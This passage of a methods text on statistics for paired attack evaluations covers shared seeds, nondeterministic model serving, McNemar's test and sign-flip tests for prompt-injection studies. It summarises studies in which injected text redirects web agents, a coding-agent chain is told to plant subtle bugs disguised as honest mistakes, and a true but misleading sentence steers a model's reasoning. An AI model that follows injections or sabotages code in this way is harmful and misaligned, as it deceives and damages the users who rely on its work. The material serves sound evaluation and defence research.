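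A seed can have a much larger effect when it controls more than word choice. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, simulated an economy of 100 households in which a government learns its tax policy, with and without a universal basic income. The seed fixed the starting conditions, the random events and the randomness in learning. Sharma ran both versions under the same 22 seeds for each of three policy goals, then correlated the two versions' results for national income and wealth inequality. Five of the six correlations exceeded 0.9, and the lowest was 0.681.

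With equal variances and a correlation of 0.9 between paired outcomes, a paired design is as precise as an independent one with ten times as many runs. In one of Sharma's comparisons, the paired 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality (measured by the Gini coefficient, from 0 to 1) was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that each seed leads the learning towards one of a few broad tax regimes, and that adding the basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime. The gain from pairing depends on the system, and a negative correlation would make a paired design less precise than an independent one.

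### What happens to shared noise after an injection

A jailbreak usually changes the prompt before the model has written anything, so the attacked and clean runs have different probabilities from the first token. An injection reaches an agent later, in a web page or a tool's output. Both runs have the same text until then, so a shared seed keeps them identical up to the injection if the server also reproduces its outputs exactly. The evaluator then gets the same matched opening as in a forked replay, without having to save and restore a run.

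This matched opening also helps the attack reach the agent. *MetaPI* (2026), which converts ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, records an attack as "not delivered" if the agent takes a different path from the clean run and never meets the text containing the injection. It offers a replay mode that repeats the recorded actions up to the injection, but its main results come from fresh runs because some defences must build up their own state from the first step.

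After the injection, the two runs' random draws quickly fall out of alignment. The injected text changes the token probabilities, so at some point the runs choose different tokens. Each run then continues from its own text, which pushes the probabilities further apart. The draws also stop corresponding to the same words, because the sampler uses them in order. Suppose the attacked agent writes an extra 12-token sentence about a warning it has read, then returns to the plan it followed in the clean run. Every later draw is off by 12 places, so noise that favoured "Submit" in the clean run applies to an unrelated word in the attacked run.

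Two outputs rarely realign once they differ, even when the prompt is the same. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent them again while the server was handling other requests. The two outputs typically matched for the first several hundred tokens, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately. An evaluator could limit the misalignment by reseeding the random number generator at each step of the agent's run, using a seed computed from the task and the step number. The random draws would then line up at the start of each step, although the two agents would still be reading different histories.

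Corvelo Benz et al. and Zhang et al. always compared models on identical prompts, and neither team measured the gain for attacked runs. Their results therefore don't show how much a shared sampler seed helps in an attack study, and the mechanism suggests it would help less. An evaluator who has run each task under several seeds can measure the gain directly by comparing the clean run under seed 1 with the attacked run under seed 1, and then with the attacked run under seed 2. If same-seed and different-seed pairs disagree equally often, sharing the seed has not helped.

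An environment seed is easier to keep matched because an injection doesn't change the starting scene. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, each test seed fixes one scene, and the robot runs in it with and without an intervention. For a web agent, the seed could fix the customer records, stock levels and account balances.

Random events during the run need more care. In an environment with randomly failing tools, like Pakhomov and Nijkamp's, one extra tool call in the attacked run can change which later calls fail. The evaluator can prevent this by computing each event's random number from the environment seed, the tool's name and the number of times the agent has called that tool. The third search call, for example, then fails in both runs or in neither, whatever else the agent has done.

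### A separate seed for each task

Running a whole benchmark under seed 1, then again under seed 2, is convenient, but it gives every task in a run the same noise if the software restarts the random number generator for each task. If the noise value for "B" is large at the first position, the model's answers shift towards B on every multiple-choice question answered at that position. In that run, the model is more likely to be right on all the questions whose correct answer is B and wrong on all the others.

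In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had small models answer the same questions 30 to 100 times and looked for groups of questions that a model tended to get right or wrong on the same passes. Ali detected no groups in 12 experiments that used a separate seed for every answer. Clear groups appeared in the one experiment where all questions in a pass shared a seed, and the letter of the correct answer explained 73% of the variation in how strongly each question belonged to the main group.

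Such groups invalidate the usual standard error, which treats tasks as independent. If the differences on 150 tasks have an average correlation of r, the variance of their mean is 1 + 149r times its value under independence. A correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by 2.49 and the standard error by 1.58. The effect on a total score can be much smaller, because a draw that helps questions with answer B hurts questions with other answers. As Ali notes, comparing questions can reveal the problem even when the number of correct answers per pass looks normal. The evidence comes from a single shared-seed experiment with one-letter answers. Agents write long texts that soon diverge between tasks, so the problem is probably smaller for them.

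Ali recommends a separate seed for each sampled answer. In a paired experiment, the equivalent is a different seed for each task and repeat, shared by the clean and attacked runs. The evaluator can compute it from only the task's identifier and the repeat number, so that it is the same in both runs. This takes no extra effort and keeps whatever benefit the shared seed provides within the pair.

### Outputs that change with the load on the server

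Identical requests with the same seed can still produce different text because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, with three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

A model server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Its low-level programs, called kernels, split up long sums in whatever way is fastest for the current batch size. When other users send more requests, the batch grows, which can change the order of additions and therefore the last digits of the model's probabilities. The model usually still picks the same token, but occasionally two tokens are so close that the rounding difference changes which one it picks, and the rest of the text builds on that token.

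Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies changing batch sizes as the main cause of differing outputs. It argues that a server given exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs, which counts against the common explanation that processors finish their parallel work in an unpredictable order. But batch size depends on what other users send, which a user cannot control. In the paper's experiment, a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and the sampler has no role. It gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

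A change in wording often leaves the score unchanged. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,319 GSM8K problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16.

Agents are more exposed to this variation because an early difference can lead to different actions and therefore to different information. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The runs covered all 12 combinations of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings, with ten runs of each combination on every problem. The gap between a combination's best and worst single-run scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage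 points. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the model's recommended setting, and sometimes more. At temperature zero, DeepSWE-preview's ten scores with one agent program ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%, and Qwen3-32B's ten scores with the other program ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. This variation includes randomness from the coding environment as well as the server.

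Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the evaluator measures. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who wants to know how an attack affects a deployed agent should use the deployment's settings and accept the noise.

### Deterministic serving and its cost

Engineers can remove the effect of load by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers to the Feynman prompt. The kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

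Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes based on this idea. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total throughput fell by 56%.

Newer systems reduce this slowdown. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, recomputes it in fixed-size blocks and goes back whenever a token differs. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size, so the standard kernels always add in the same order. Its throughput was 15–324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. DETENT keeps the fast kernels but stops the server from switching between them as the load changes. It took 1.04 to 1.17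 times the standard time per token.

Reproducible outputs require a deterministic sampler as well as a deterministic model. Requests move between positions in a batch as other requests finish, so Zhao and colleagues attach the state of the random-number generator to the request rather than to its position. Otherwise, a request that moved would receive another request's draws. Xin and colleagues found a related failure in SGLang's deterministic mode. Its seeded outputs were stable when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling, but changed in all 20 tests where one neighbouring request used a different sampling method.

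The deterministic modes also don't always make the model's own calculations repeatable. In *Vosti* (September 2026), Qin, Du and colleagues tested vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, how the server divided up a long prompt, and whether it reused calculations stored from an earlier request. They compared the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities, and counted a difference in even one bit as a mismatch. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic configurations matched every time. On Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every category of test. One vLLM configuration matched in only 193 of 296 batch comparisons and in none of the 90 comparisons that divided the prompt differently.

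Most differences this small would not change the chosen token, and Qin and colleagues say they are not necessarily bugs. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. An evaluator who relies on a deterministic mode should still test it on the actual model and hardware by sending the same seeded requests alone and under heavy load and comparing the outputs.

With a hosted model, the evaluator has less control. The provider's documentation shows whether the interface accepts a seed, but a seed can fix only the sampler's draws. The version, load and routing behind a hosted model's name can change at any time, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) point out in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They ran six combinations of coding agent and hosted model 52 times each on one machine-learning task, with all their own settings fixed. They measured accuracy by the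 area under the ROC curve. Its typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the six combinations' averages.

In their main experiments, the "seed" was only a label on each run, and the code never read it. In other studies too, runs with the same seed number may not share the same randomness.

Full determinism would also leave some of the variation in a paired comparison uncontrolled. It makes the two runs identical up to the injection and lets others reproduce the result. After the injection, the prompts differ, and a small change in wording can alter a close decision just as a rounding difference can. A fully deterministic agent that fails an attacked run will fail the same way every time that run is repeated, but it might not fail with a trivially different version of the injection, so a single result can still depend a lot on chance.

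### Seeds hidden in the test software

This kind of luck can come from parts of the system that the evaluator doesn't think of as random. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* gives the example of Python's hash seed, which affects the order in which a program lists the members of a set. Agent Security Bench, a test of injections against tool-using agents, stores an agent's tools in a set, so the hash seed determines whether the agent sees the attacker's tool first or last.

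With the same hash seed and a deterministic server, each of seven agents gave identical results on all 400 test cases in every run. Changing the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts, which an evaluator who fixed the seed would not have seen. The overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled.

The hidden seed can affect a paired comparison of defences. A prompt-based defence lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate by 4.5 points under one pair of seeds and by 1.8 points under another. The seed alone could make two undefended runs of the same agent differ by up to 5 points.

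Giving both runs of a pair the same tool order removes this difference within the pair, but using one order for every pair makes the result depend on that order. For three of the seven agents, alphabetical order gave a higher attack success rate than reverse alphabetical order, by up to 19 points, because the benchmark's naming scheme puts the attackers' tools first. The paper's remedy is to shuffle the tools separately for each case, using a key that the evaluator fixes in advance, so that the order, like the sampler seed, is the same within each pair but varies between pairs. Repeating the experiment with several keys then averages over many orders.

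### What unmatched noise does to the comparison

Variation that a shared seed does not control makes the difference within each pair less predictable, but it does not by itself push the average difference up or down, as long as it affects clean and attacked runs in the same way. For example, rounding differences are as likely to turn a failure into a pass as a pass into a failure, in both clean and attacked runs. The evaluator loses statistical power, which running more pairs can restore.

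This assurance depends on running the two members of each pair close together in random order, as the previous section recommends, so that server load affects both conditions equally. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, load had little effect on accuracy, with Qwen3-30B-A3B scoring between 93.7% and 94.0% at the three load levels. Load could have a much larger effect on an agent that has to finish before a time-out.

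Noise also limits what any single pair can show. An agent that passes a task without the attack and fails it with the attack might have failed a second clean run too. To find out how often an agent passes one clean run and fails another, the evaluator has to pair clean runs of the same task.

### The clean-versus-clean comparison

In the running example, the base agent passed 95 of the 150 tasks in all three clean runs, failed 22 in all three, and had mixed results on the other 33. The three runs of each task form three pairs. On a mixed task, two runs agree and the third differs from both, so two of the three pairs disagree. That gives 33 × 2 = 66 disagreements among 450 clean-versus-clean pairs, or 14.7%. In the paired table from the first section, 161 of the 450 clean-versus-attacked pairs disagree, or 35.8%.

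The direction of the changes is more informative than the total. Each of the 337 passing clean runs can be matched with two other clean runs of the same task. In 66 of these 674 comparisons, the other run failed. The 113 failing clean runs give 226 comparisons, and in 66 of those the other run passed.

| | Second run is clean | Second run is attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pass followed by a fail | 9.8% | 39.8% |
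| Clean fail followed by a pass | 29.2% | 23.9% |
| All pairs that disagree | 14.7% | 35.8% |

An agent that has passed once is therefore about four times as likely to fail the next attempt if the attacker is present. Failures turn into passes slightly less often under attack than in clean reruns. Hashmi and colleagues attributed the 27 pairs that improved under attack to run-to-run variation, and these figures support that explanation, since chance alone would have produced about 33 such pairs.

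Task completion drops by 23.8 points, as calculated earlier from the losses minus the gains. Subtracting the disagreement rates, 14.7 from 35.8, gives 21.1 points, which does not measure the attack's effect because disagreement rates ignore direction. If an agent passes a task half the time without an attack, two clean runs of that task disagree half the time, with gains and losses equally common. If an attack then makes the agent fail every time, a clean run and an attacked run also disagree half the time, but every disagreement is a loss.

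The clean runs also show how much variation a perfect sampler seed could control. If the agent passes a task with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single run's score. Halving the 14.7% disagreement rate gives an average variance of 0.073 from rerunning the same task. The total variance of the clean scores was 0.188, so rerun noise accounts for about 39% of it. The other 61% comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, which matching on the task already controls for.

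The same figure provides a rough check for the shared-seed problem that Ali found. If the 150 tasks varied independently, the number of passes per seed should have a standard deviation of about √(150 × 0.073), or 3.3 tasks. The actual totals were 114, 110 and 113, with a standard deviation of 2.1. This gives no sign that an unlucky seed lowered many scores at once, but three totals are too few to reliably detect a moderate problem.

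Repeating clean runs with different seeds, as in this example, measures variation from both the sampler and the server. If the repeats use the same seed, they measure only the variation that the seed does not control. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* calls the disagreement between such exact repeats the floor, which is zero on a fully deterministic system. When the clean and attacked runs share seeds that do match their randomness, clean repeats with different seeds will overstate the noise within a pair. Running a few tasks both ways shows whether the difference matters for a particular system.

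## McNemar's test for pass-or-fail outcomes

When an agent repeats a set of tasks with no attack, some passes turn into fails and about as many fails turn into passes. Under a damaging attack, more passes turn into fails than fails into passes. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the clean run passed, and c the number in which only the attacked run passed. McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published it in 1947 as a way to compare two percentages measured on the same people.

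### Each discordant pair as a coin toss

Suppose the attack has no effect on a task that the agent passes with probability p. If the two runs are independent, the chance of a clean pass and an attacked fail is p(1 − p), and so is the chance of the reverse. Each chance is 4.75% on a task the agent passes 95% of the time and 25% on a task it passes half the time. Tasks therefore produce discordant pairs at different rates, but any discordant pair is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A shared seed makes the two runs agree more often, but the two directions of disagreement stay equally likely.

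If the pairs are independent of one another, the losses behave like heads in n = b + c tosses of a fair coin. The number of losses follows a binomial distribution with probability one half:

P(k losses among n discordant pairs) = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula doesn't contain the pass probabilities, which the evaluator doesn't know, so it holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks.

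This derivation uses the stricter null hypothesis, that the attack has no effect on any task. The test also works for the hypothesis of no average effect if the tasks are a random sample from a larger population. Under that hypothesis, gains and losses balance in the population, so a discordant pair is still equally likely to be a gain or a loss. With a fixed list of tasks, the coin model can overstate the variation. For example, an attack that always breaks the same twenty tasks and repairs the same twenty others would produce a 20–20 split in every experiment, whereas the split from forty coin tosses would vary. In that case the test raises fewer false alarms than its cut-off allows.

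McNemar's test ignores pairs that agree because they carry no information about the direction of the effect, but the number of such pairs still affects its size. Nine losses and two gains are a drop of 35 percentage points among 20 pairs but only 0.7 points among 1,000, and the test gives the same p-value in both cases.

### Four p-values from one table

Four common methods turn b and c into a p-value. All are two-sided, meaning they count a surplus of gains as well as a surplus of losses, because malicious instructions sometimes improve an agent's results.

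The exact version adds up the binomial probabilities. With b = 9 and c = 2, there are 11 tosses and 2¹¹ = 2,048 equally likely sequences. The number of sequences with two or fewer gains is 1 + 11 + 55 = 67. An equal number have two or fewer losses, so p = 134/2,048 = 0.065. In general, with m as the smaller of b and c:

exact p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

If b equals c, this formula gives more than 1, and the p-value is 1.

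The mid-p version, which goes back to a 1961 paper by H. O. Lancaster, counts half the probability of the observed split and the full probability of anything more extreme. Of the 134 sequences above, 110 have exactly a 9–2 split in either direction. Subtracting half of those 110, or 55, leaves 79 sequences, so the mid-p value is 79/2,048, or 0.039.

The chi-square version replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve. Under the null hypothesis, b has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. Its distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is (b − c)/√(b + c), and the square of this is McNemar's original statistic:

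χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For counts of 9 and 2, the statistic is 49/11 = 4.45, and a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives p = 0.035. The chi-square distribution is continuous but counts are whole numbers, so Edwards proposed a continuity correction in 1948 that subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring. The statistic becomes 36/11 = 3.27 and p rises to 0.070.

| Version | Calculation for b = 9, c = 2 | p-value |
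|---|---|---|
| Exact | 134/2,048 | 0.065 |
| Mid-p | 79/2,048 | 0.039 |
| Chi-square | 49/11 = 4.45 | 0.035 |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 36/11 = 3.27 | 0.070 |

At a cut-off of 0.05, this result is significant under the uncorrected chi-square and mid-p versions but not under the exact and continuity-corrected versions. They split this way because the continuity correction approximates the exact p-value, while the mid-p value is usually close to the uncorrected chi-square p-value.

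### The fewest discordant pairs that can be significant

With n discordant pairs, the exact two-sided p-value is smallest when all of them go the same way, which gives 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. Five losses and no gains give 2/32 = 0.0625, and six losses and no gains give 2/64 ≈ 0.031. The test therefore needs at least six discordant pairs to reach p < 0.05, even if the benchmark has 1,000 tasks.

Every gain raises the number of losses required. The table shows the smallest number of losses that gives p < 0.05.

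| Gains (c) | Exact | Mid-p | Chi-square | Corrected chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 12 |

For the four losses and no gains in the first row, the uncorrected chi-square test gives p = 0.046. That is too low, because four fair coins all land the same way one time in eight (p = 0.125).

### Which version to report

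The exact test's guarantee makes it stricter than its nominal 5%, as in the earlier coin example. With 10, 11 and 12 discordant pairs, its actual false-alarm rates are 2.1%, 1.2% and 3.9%, compared with 2.1%, 6.5% and 3.9% for mid-p. Mid-p can therefore exceed 5%, but the number of discordant pairs varies between repetitions of an experiment, so the high and low rates tend to average out.

In a 2013 paper on McNemar's test in medical research, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake compared four versions of the test. The mid-p version stayed within its nominal false-alarm rate in all 9,595 scenarios they examined and had almost as much power as the uncorrected chi-square version, which often slightly exceeded its nominal rate. They found the exact and continuity-corrected chi-square versions too conservative and advised against both.

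Another option is an exact unconditional test, which Suissa and Shuster developed for matched pairs in 1991. McNemar's exact test treats the number of discordant pairs as fixed, whereas the unconditional test allows it to vary. It calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one for every possible underlying rate of discordance, and the highest of these is the p-value. This still keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level and recovers most of the power that McNemar's exact test loses, but it needs special software and treats the tasks as a random sample. For 9 losses and 2 gains among 150 pairs, ranking possible results by McNemar's statistic gives a p-value of about 0.04, close to mid-p. Fagerland and colleagues recommended both this test and mid-p, which they considered nearly equivalent, and regarded mid-p as easier.

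More recently, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the four versions above and a paired bootstrap on simulated pass-or-fail results for two models answering the same 500 questions. The bootstrap repeatedly redraws the questions at random with replacement and rejects the null hypothesis if the middle 95% of the resulting differences excludes zero. The study ran 1,500 simulated experiments in each of five settings, varying the models' accuracy and the correlation between their answers.

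| Version | Largest error in the 5% false-alarm rate (points) | Median power (target 80%) | Largest departure from target power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.9 | 79% | 5.3 |
| Mid-p | 0.8 | 79% | 5.9 |
| Paired bootstrap | 0.9 | 79% | 5.2 |
| Exact | 1.1 | 76% | 10.2 |
| Corrected chi-square | 1.1 | 76% | 10.6 |

The false-alarm errors are small, and the simulation's random error of about 0.6 points could explain much of them. The loss of power is clearer, since the exact and corrected versions typically detect a real difference about 3 points less often, and in the worst setting they fell about 10 points short of the target. These results are for 500 questions, so we can infer little from them about an experiment with only a dozen discordant pairs, where the versions differ most.

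The chi-square and exact versions of McNemar's test can disagree even in a large experiment. Kotawala compared two language models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Their accuracies differed by 0.46 percentage points. The chi-square test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054, so only the first fell below the 0.05 cut-off. These figures imply that one model was right and the other wrong on roughly 550 questions, and that one model answered about 46 more questions correctly than the other. This was the only one of seven close comparisons in which the choice of test changed whether the difference was significant. Both p-values are equally weak evidence for a gap of about half a point.

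For most attack studies, mid-p is a reasonable default. The exact test is better when a false claim that an attack works would have serious consequences, or when readers are likely to want a strict guarantee. The uncorrected chi-square is adequate when there are many discordant pairs. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* follows a common rule, using it for 25 or more discordant pairs and the exact test for fewer. The continuity correction has little purpose now that any computer can calculate the exact value, but R's standard McNemar function still applies it by default. The equivalent function in Python's statsmodels defaults to the exact test, so the same 9–2 split gives 0.070 in R and 0.065 in statsmodels. An evaluator should choose the version before seeing the data and report it along with b and c, so that readers can calculate the others.

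### The web agent: a p-value and an interval

In the running example, the base web agent lost 134 tasks and gained 27 when facing the attacker Adv v1. The calculation here treats all 450 pairs as independent, although each task appears three times. The next section accounts for this repetition. The chi-square statistic is 107²/161 = 71.1. The exact p-value is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and all four versions of the test give p-values below 10⁻¹⁶.

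When a paper doesn't report b and c, pass totals alone can sometimes show whether a difference is significant. Under the second of the three seeds, 110 of the 150 clean runs and 80 of the attacked runs passed, so losses exceeded gains by 30. Only 40 clean runs failed, which limits gains to 40 and losses to 70. Even that least favourable split gives an exact p-value below 0.006. The bound is enough here because the drop is large. Totals of 110 and 105 would be compatible with anything from five losses and no gains to 45 losses and 40 gains.

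To measure the harm, the evaluator needs a confidence interval for the difference in pass rates. With N pairs, the usual 95% interval is

(b − c)/N ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

The second part is the paired standard error from the first section, rewritten in terms of b and c. For the web agent's drop of 23.8 percentage points, the interval runs from 18.7 to 28.8.

This formula is unreliable when there are few discordant pairs. The smallest model in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* had none on 164 problems, so the formula gives an interval from zero to zero, as if the experiment had ruled out any effect of sabotage. In 2005, Agresti and Min proposed adding half a pair to each of the four cells before calculating, which gives an interval from −1.2 to 1.2 points for this model. The adjustment barely changes the web agent's interval, which becomes 18.6 to 28.7 points, because 161 of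 its 450 pairs were discordant.

The usual interval can also exclude zero when the test is not significant, or include zero when it is, because the two calculations estimate the variance differently. Tango's 1998 score interval excludes zero exactly when the uncorrected chi-square test is significant. Liddell's 1983 exact interval for the ratio of losses to gains agrees with the exact test. The web agent had five losses for every gain, with an interval from about three to eight. This ratio is harder to interpret as harm because it depends on how many gains the agent's ordinary run-to-run variation produces.

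Hashmi and colleagues published enough figures to repeat the calculation for the later versions of the attacker and for the fully trained agent against Adv v1. The intervals below use the Agresti–Min adjustment.

| Agent and attacker | b | c | Drop in completion (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent, Adv v1 | 134 | 27 | 23.8 | 18.6 to 28.7 |
| Base agent, Adv v2 | 143 | 22 | 26.9 | 21.8 to 31.8 |
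| Base agent, Adv v3 | 155 | 21 | 29.8 | 24.6 to 34.7 |
| Trained agent, Adv v1 | 112 | 29 | 18.4 | 13.5 to 23.2 |

All four p-values are below 10⁻¹¹, so they do not help rank the attackers or the agents. Later attackers caused larger drops for the base agent, and the first attacker caused a smaller drop for the trained agent than for the base agent. Determining whether these differences exceed chance requires a test that compares the drops directly.

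### Sabotage in a chain of coding agents

*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* reports b and c for every comparison. It studies a chain of agents that imitates a software team, in which a product manager, an architect and a project manager each write a plan before an engineer writes the code. In sabotaged runs, the engineer is instructed to insert subtle bugs that look like honest mistakes. A second version of the chain adds a reviewer and a "fixer", which rewrites the code if the reviewer reports a problem. All the agents in a chain run on the same model.

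The table gives five of the comparisons that used the simpler of the paper's two prompt styles.

| Model | Fixer | Broken (b) | Repaired (c) | Drop (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-27B | No | 88 | 0 | 53.7 | < 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Gemma 3-4B | No | 14 | 1 | 7.9 | 0.00098 |
| Gemma 3-4B | Yes | 6 | 0 | 3.7 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3-12B | Yes | 11 | 3 | 4.9 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.000 |

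The largest Qwen model solved 97.6% of the problems without sabotage and 43.9% with it. Adding the reviewer and fixer brought the sabotaged chain back to 97.0%. Without a fixer, sabotage lowered the smaller Qwen models' scores much less, and *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* attributes this to stronger models being better at following any instruction, including one to write convincing bugs.

The two Gemma results with a fixer show that p-values and effect sizes can rank comparisons differently. The 12B model had the larger drop but also the larger p-value, because its three repairs are evidence that problems can flip in either direction. The 4B model's 6–0 split is the smallest result that can be significant in an exact test. The 12B model's 11–3 split falls just short of significance, though mid-p would give 0.035.

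Choosing mid-p would not have changed the paper's conclusion about either model. To limit false alarms across many tests, the study applied the Holm correction to each set of ten. This correction requires the smallest p-value in a set to be below 0.05/10 = 0.005, the next smallest to be below 0.05/9, and so on. No comparison with a fixer met this requirement, but for Gemma 3-12B the Agresti–Min interval contains only losses, from 0.3 to 9.3 points.

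In these runs the model always chose the most probable token, and the paper describes its results as deterministic. If repeating a run always gives the same answer, a single discordant pair shows, without a test, that the malicious instructions changed the outcome on that problem. The randomness in the coin-toss model must then come from the choice of problems. The p-value is evidence about whether sabotage would break more problems than it repairs in a wider population, assuming these 164 problems resemble a random sample of it.

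### A true sentence that misleads

McNemar's test applies to any two pass-or-fail results on the same case, including two attacked runs scored on attack success. *ASPI* used the exact version to compare injections in the user's original request with injections in the user's answer to a clarifying question. The change in attack success from the first setting to the second ranged from about +25 points for Qwen3-32B to −20 points for Claude Opus 4.7.

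A matched control attack can also show which part of an attack causes its effect. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that adds one sentence to the evidence a model is reading. The sentence is meant to be true and supported by the source, but it casts doubt on a step between the evidence and the right conclusion. In one case, the attack added a correct note that a piece of code wrote within its memory limits, and the model dismissed a different vulnerability that was still there.

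Hu and colleagues tested whether the choice of reasoning step matters by running a control attack on the same model and the same 100 medical questions. The control used the same kind of sentence but aimed it at a step that did not decide the answer. Both attacks had three attempts per question. On 31 questions only the targeted attack succeeded, and on 3 only the control did. The test treats these 34 questions as fair coin tosses, for which 1 + 34 + 561 + 5,984 = 6,580 possible sequences have three or fewer heads. Doubling this count and dividing by 2³⁴ gives p = 7.66 × 10⁻⁷.

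The control succeeded on 27% of the questions and the targeted attack on 55%. The 28-point difference, with an Agresti–Min interval from about 17 to 37 points, is the benefit of aiming at a decisive step. This difference is smaller than the attack's full effect because the control sentence was also an attack that often worked.

A second control kept the decisive step but replaced the misleading sentence with a neutral restatement of the evidence. On the medical questions, the split was 46 to 2 in favour of the misleading version. On 100 software-security cases, it was 19 to 10, with p = 0.136 and an interval from about −1 to 19 points. For software, the experiment therefore does not establish how much of the attack's success comes from casting doubt and how much from drawing attention to certain evidence.

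In another experiment, Hu and colleagues deliberately avoided McNemar's test. They had teams of three models debate the attacked evidence and counted how often a team's answer changed. They selected 232 cases where the team began with the right answer and 232 where it began with the wrong one. After the debate, 55 right answers had become wrong and 11 wrong answers had become right. McNemar's test would use these counts as b and c, but they depend partly on how many right and wrong starting answers the experimenters chose to include. Had they selected 300 right and 100 wrong answers, and had debate changed 10% of each, 30 answers would have become wrong and 10 would have become right. McNemar's test would give p = 0.002 even though right and wrong answers were equally likely to change. Hu and colleagues instead compared the rates of change in the two groups, 24% and 5%, using an exact test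 that takes the group sizes as fixed (p = 3.07 × 10⁻⁹). McNemar's test has the same problem in an attack study if the evaluator selects pairs according to whether the clean run passed.

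## Permutation tests, repeated runs and shared tasks

McNemar's test takes one pass-or-fail pair from each task and treats the pairs as independent. Attack studies often depart from this design by grading reports from 0 to 100, repeating tasks under several seeds, comparing one clean run with three attackers, or trying the same injection on forty tasks. A permutation test can handle graded scores and, with a small change, repeated runs. Shared tasks and injections need more care, because 900 pairs built from 30 injections carry much less information about injections in general than 900 pairs that each use a different injection.

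### The sign-flip test

The permutation test for paired scores swaps the labels on the runs and checks how often the relabelled data look as striking as the real data:

1. For each pair, subtract the attacked score from the clean score.
2. Add up the differences.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the labels "clean" and "attacked", which reverses the sign of that pair's difference.
4. Add up the differences again.
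5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and count the totals that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

Suppose an evaluator grades an agent's reports on eight tasks. Under attack, the grade falls by 40, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 points on seven tasks and rises by 5 on the eighth, for a total loss of 140. Eight pairs have 2⁸ = 256 patterns of swaps, few enough to check them all. The total reaches 140 or more in one direction only if all eight differences point that way, or all except one of the two 5-point differences. Three patterns in each direction meet this condition, so the two-sided p-value is 6/256 = 0.023.

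The label swap in step 3 is valid if the attack has no effect on any task, because both runs of a pair then come from the same distribution and the data were as likely with swapped labels as with the real ones. This property is called exchangeability. It doesn't require normally distributed data, but it does require well-matched pairs. Randomising the running order, as recommended earlier, helps because if the attack does nothing, the coin flip that set the order also decided which result was labelled "clean". The test then repeats the randomisation that the evaluator carried out.

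### Going through every pattern or sampling them

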